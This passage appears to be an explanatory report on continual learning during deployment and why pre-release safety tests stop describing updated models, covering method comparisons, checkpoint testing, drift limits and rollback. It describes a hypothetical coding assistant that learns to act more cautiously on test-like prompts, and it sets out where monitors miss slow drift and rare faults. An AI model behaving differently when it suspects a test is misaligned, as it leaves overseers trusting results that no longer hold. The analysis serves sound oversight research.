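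*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's prompt without changing its weights, quickly improved on finance but lost almost all the gain after the biology stage. A prompt shared by several tasks can therefore suffer from forgetting, just as shared weights can. Only SDFT, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

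SDFT's conservative updates were a disadvantage when old answers had to change. In the second test, the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between monthly snapshots. With SDFT, it learned these poorly, and its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. With GEPA, it learned more of the changed facts than with any other method, scoring 0.24 by the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, produced smaller gains on changed facts without lowering the score on unchanged ones.

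The ranking changed again when the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise, a task where the rewards were mostly noise. GRPO and GEPA got worse on future years, while SDFT's accuracy on them rose to about 62%. That figure rests on limited data, because fewer future years remained as training advanced. SDFT's accuracy on past years stayed at 50%, no better than chance.

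These results favour storing individual facts outside the weights, if the system can reliably retrieve the right one. The case for updating the weights is stronger when a model must apply a learned behaviour to new situations. However, the direct comparisons used small models, and a larger model may use stored notes more effectively.

### A test result describes one set of weights

A company that changes the weights also has to decide how far its earlier test results still apply. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that evaluation before release works only because the developer freezes the model first, so users receive the same model that evaluators tested. If the model keeps learning from users, the test results soon describe weights that are no longer in use.

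The argument uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, it might learn about attack techniques from security researchers with legitimate questions. Even if nobody attacks it, it might also learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less often. Or it might learn to recognise test-like prompts and respond to them more cautiously than to other prompts. Testing more often could make this last problem worse if the tests become training data.

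These are scenarios, not experimental results, though the experiments on emergent misalignment do show that narrow training can change behaviour on unrelated subjects. The Initiative acknowledged in January 2026 that this kind of learning had not yet reached the most capable models at scale. Cursor's loop falls between the two cases, because Cursor tests each checkpoint before people use it and keeps it fixed while they do.

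Freezing a model's weights doesn't keep its test results useful forever. *Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, argues that a fixed model is not a safer alternative, because the world around it changes and the model either degrades or needs human intervention. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied such a case at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years. Continual-learning methods lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives including ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. An old test of a frozen model would still have been accurate for the old products but given little information about the new ones.

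Notes can also change a system's behavior while its weights stay fixed, as Mistral Large's rules did in the banking tasks. But notes are easier to inspect than weights, and an operator can delete a harmful note. Nobody knows how to remove a harmful lesson from the weights as reliably.

### Testing each checkpoint

The most direct response is to repeat the tests after every update, as Cursor does. This detects large losses in whatever the tests cover, but small losses can go undetected and add up. If a model scores 80% on a suite of 1,000 questions, that score estimates its general ability with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a drop of 0.2 points would look like noise. At one update every five hours, twenty such drops would lower the score by 4 points in about four days. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the trend.

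Rare faults are harder to find. A test with 1,000 random requests has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. In a system like Tab, with 400 million requests a day, that fault would occur 40,000 times a day. Some qualities also have no good test. Cursor reported in May 2026 that existing benchmarks did not capture Composer 2.5's communication style or its judgement of how much effort a task needs, both of which users care about.

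Slow tests cannot keep up with frequent updates. If experts spend two weeks looking for dangerous capabilities in one checkpoint, a five-hour cycle could produce 67 more before they finish. Updated robots are also hard to test. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that an update can weaken a safe behaviour without anyone noticing until something fails, and that the range of possible inputs makes exhaustive testing impractical.

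Developers can make each test more realistic by having the new model respond to contexts from real use and checking its responses for misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes this method, which generally predicted behaviour after release better than traditional tests did and gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. But the contexts come from before the release, so they can't show how users will react to the new model or what they will ask it to do next.

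Monitoring after release covers those cases, and Cursor caught the fall in editing this way. But it detects a fault only after users have encountered it, and only if someone measures the right quantity.

### Drift limits, rollback and restricted updates

The Oxford Martin essay proposes limiting how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it goes further. Choosing what to measure is difficult. In the two-weight network, moving from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) changes the weights by a distance of 1.12 and leaves every output the same. Moving from the same starting point to (2, 0.6) changes them by only 0.1 but raises every positive output by 20%. A limit on weight distance could therefore stop harmless changes without preventing harmful ones.

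KL divergence between the old and new outputs avoids that problem, and in some experiments it predicted forgetting well. But it covers only the prompts that someone measures, and an average can hide a serious change. If an update completely changes the answer to one prompt in 100,000, with a divergence of 10 on that prompt, the average rises by 0.0001. Divergence also increases when the model learns something useful, so a rise can show that the model needs a new evaluation, but not whether it has improved or got worse.

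The essay suggests also checking the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour after each update. That might catch damage before it affects the outputs, but the monitoring tool would have to still work after the update, and frozen probes often need at least a new threshold. The essay also proposes keeping a log of everything the model learned, which would help investigators trace a fault after someone had found it.

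Rollback means restoring an earlier checkpoint. It returns exactly the old weights, so earlier tests of those weights apply again. It depends on some other check to detect the fault, and it can't undo what the faulty model has already done. If training then continues with the same reward, the fault may return. For example, Composer could have learned the same trick again if an older version had been restored without counting its broken tool calls.

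Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make rollback easier in *In-Cell Learning* by restricting the update. Their method applies to models stored at low precision, with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels. Each level stands for an interval of values, which they call a cell, and training may move a weight only within its cell. Rounding the updated weights therefore gives back the released file exactly. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released model. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they confirmed this for all 6.9 billion restricted weights after each of six tasks.

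This check detects any weight that leaves its cell, but it can't detect a change in behaviour. If a file stores the two-weight network as (2, 0.5), with levels 0.5 apart, u can lie anywhere between 1.75 and 2.25, and w between 0.25 and 0.75. All of these values round to the same file, but the output for x = 1 can range from 0.44 to 1.69. Liu and colleagues state that tests of the released model do not apply to the updated one.

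The restriction also limits learning. With replay of earlier material, the 8-billion-parameter model retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. But its score on newly learned tasks fell from 0.761 at the start of one run to 0.376 at the end. To make room for more learning, the researchers also had to re-round the weights after every second task. Each re-rounding changed about a third of the stored values and produced a new file that needed its own tests.
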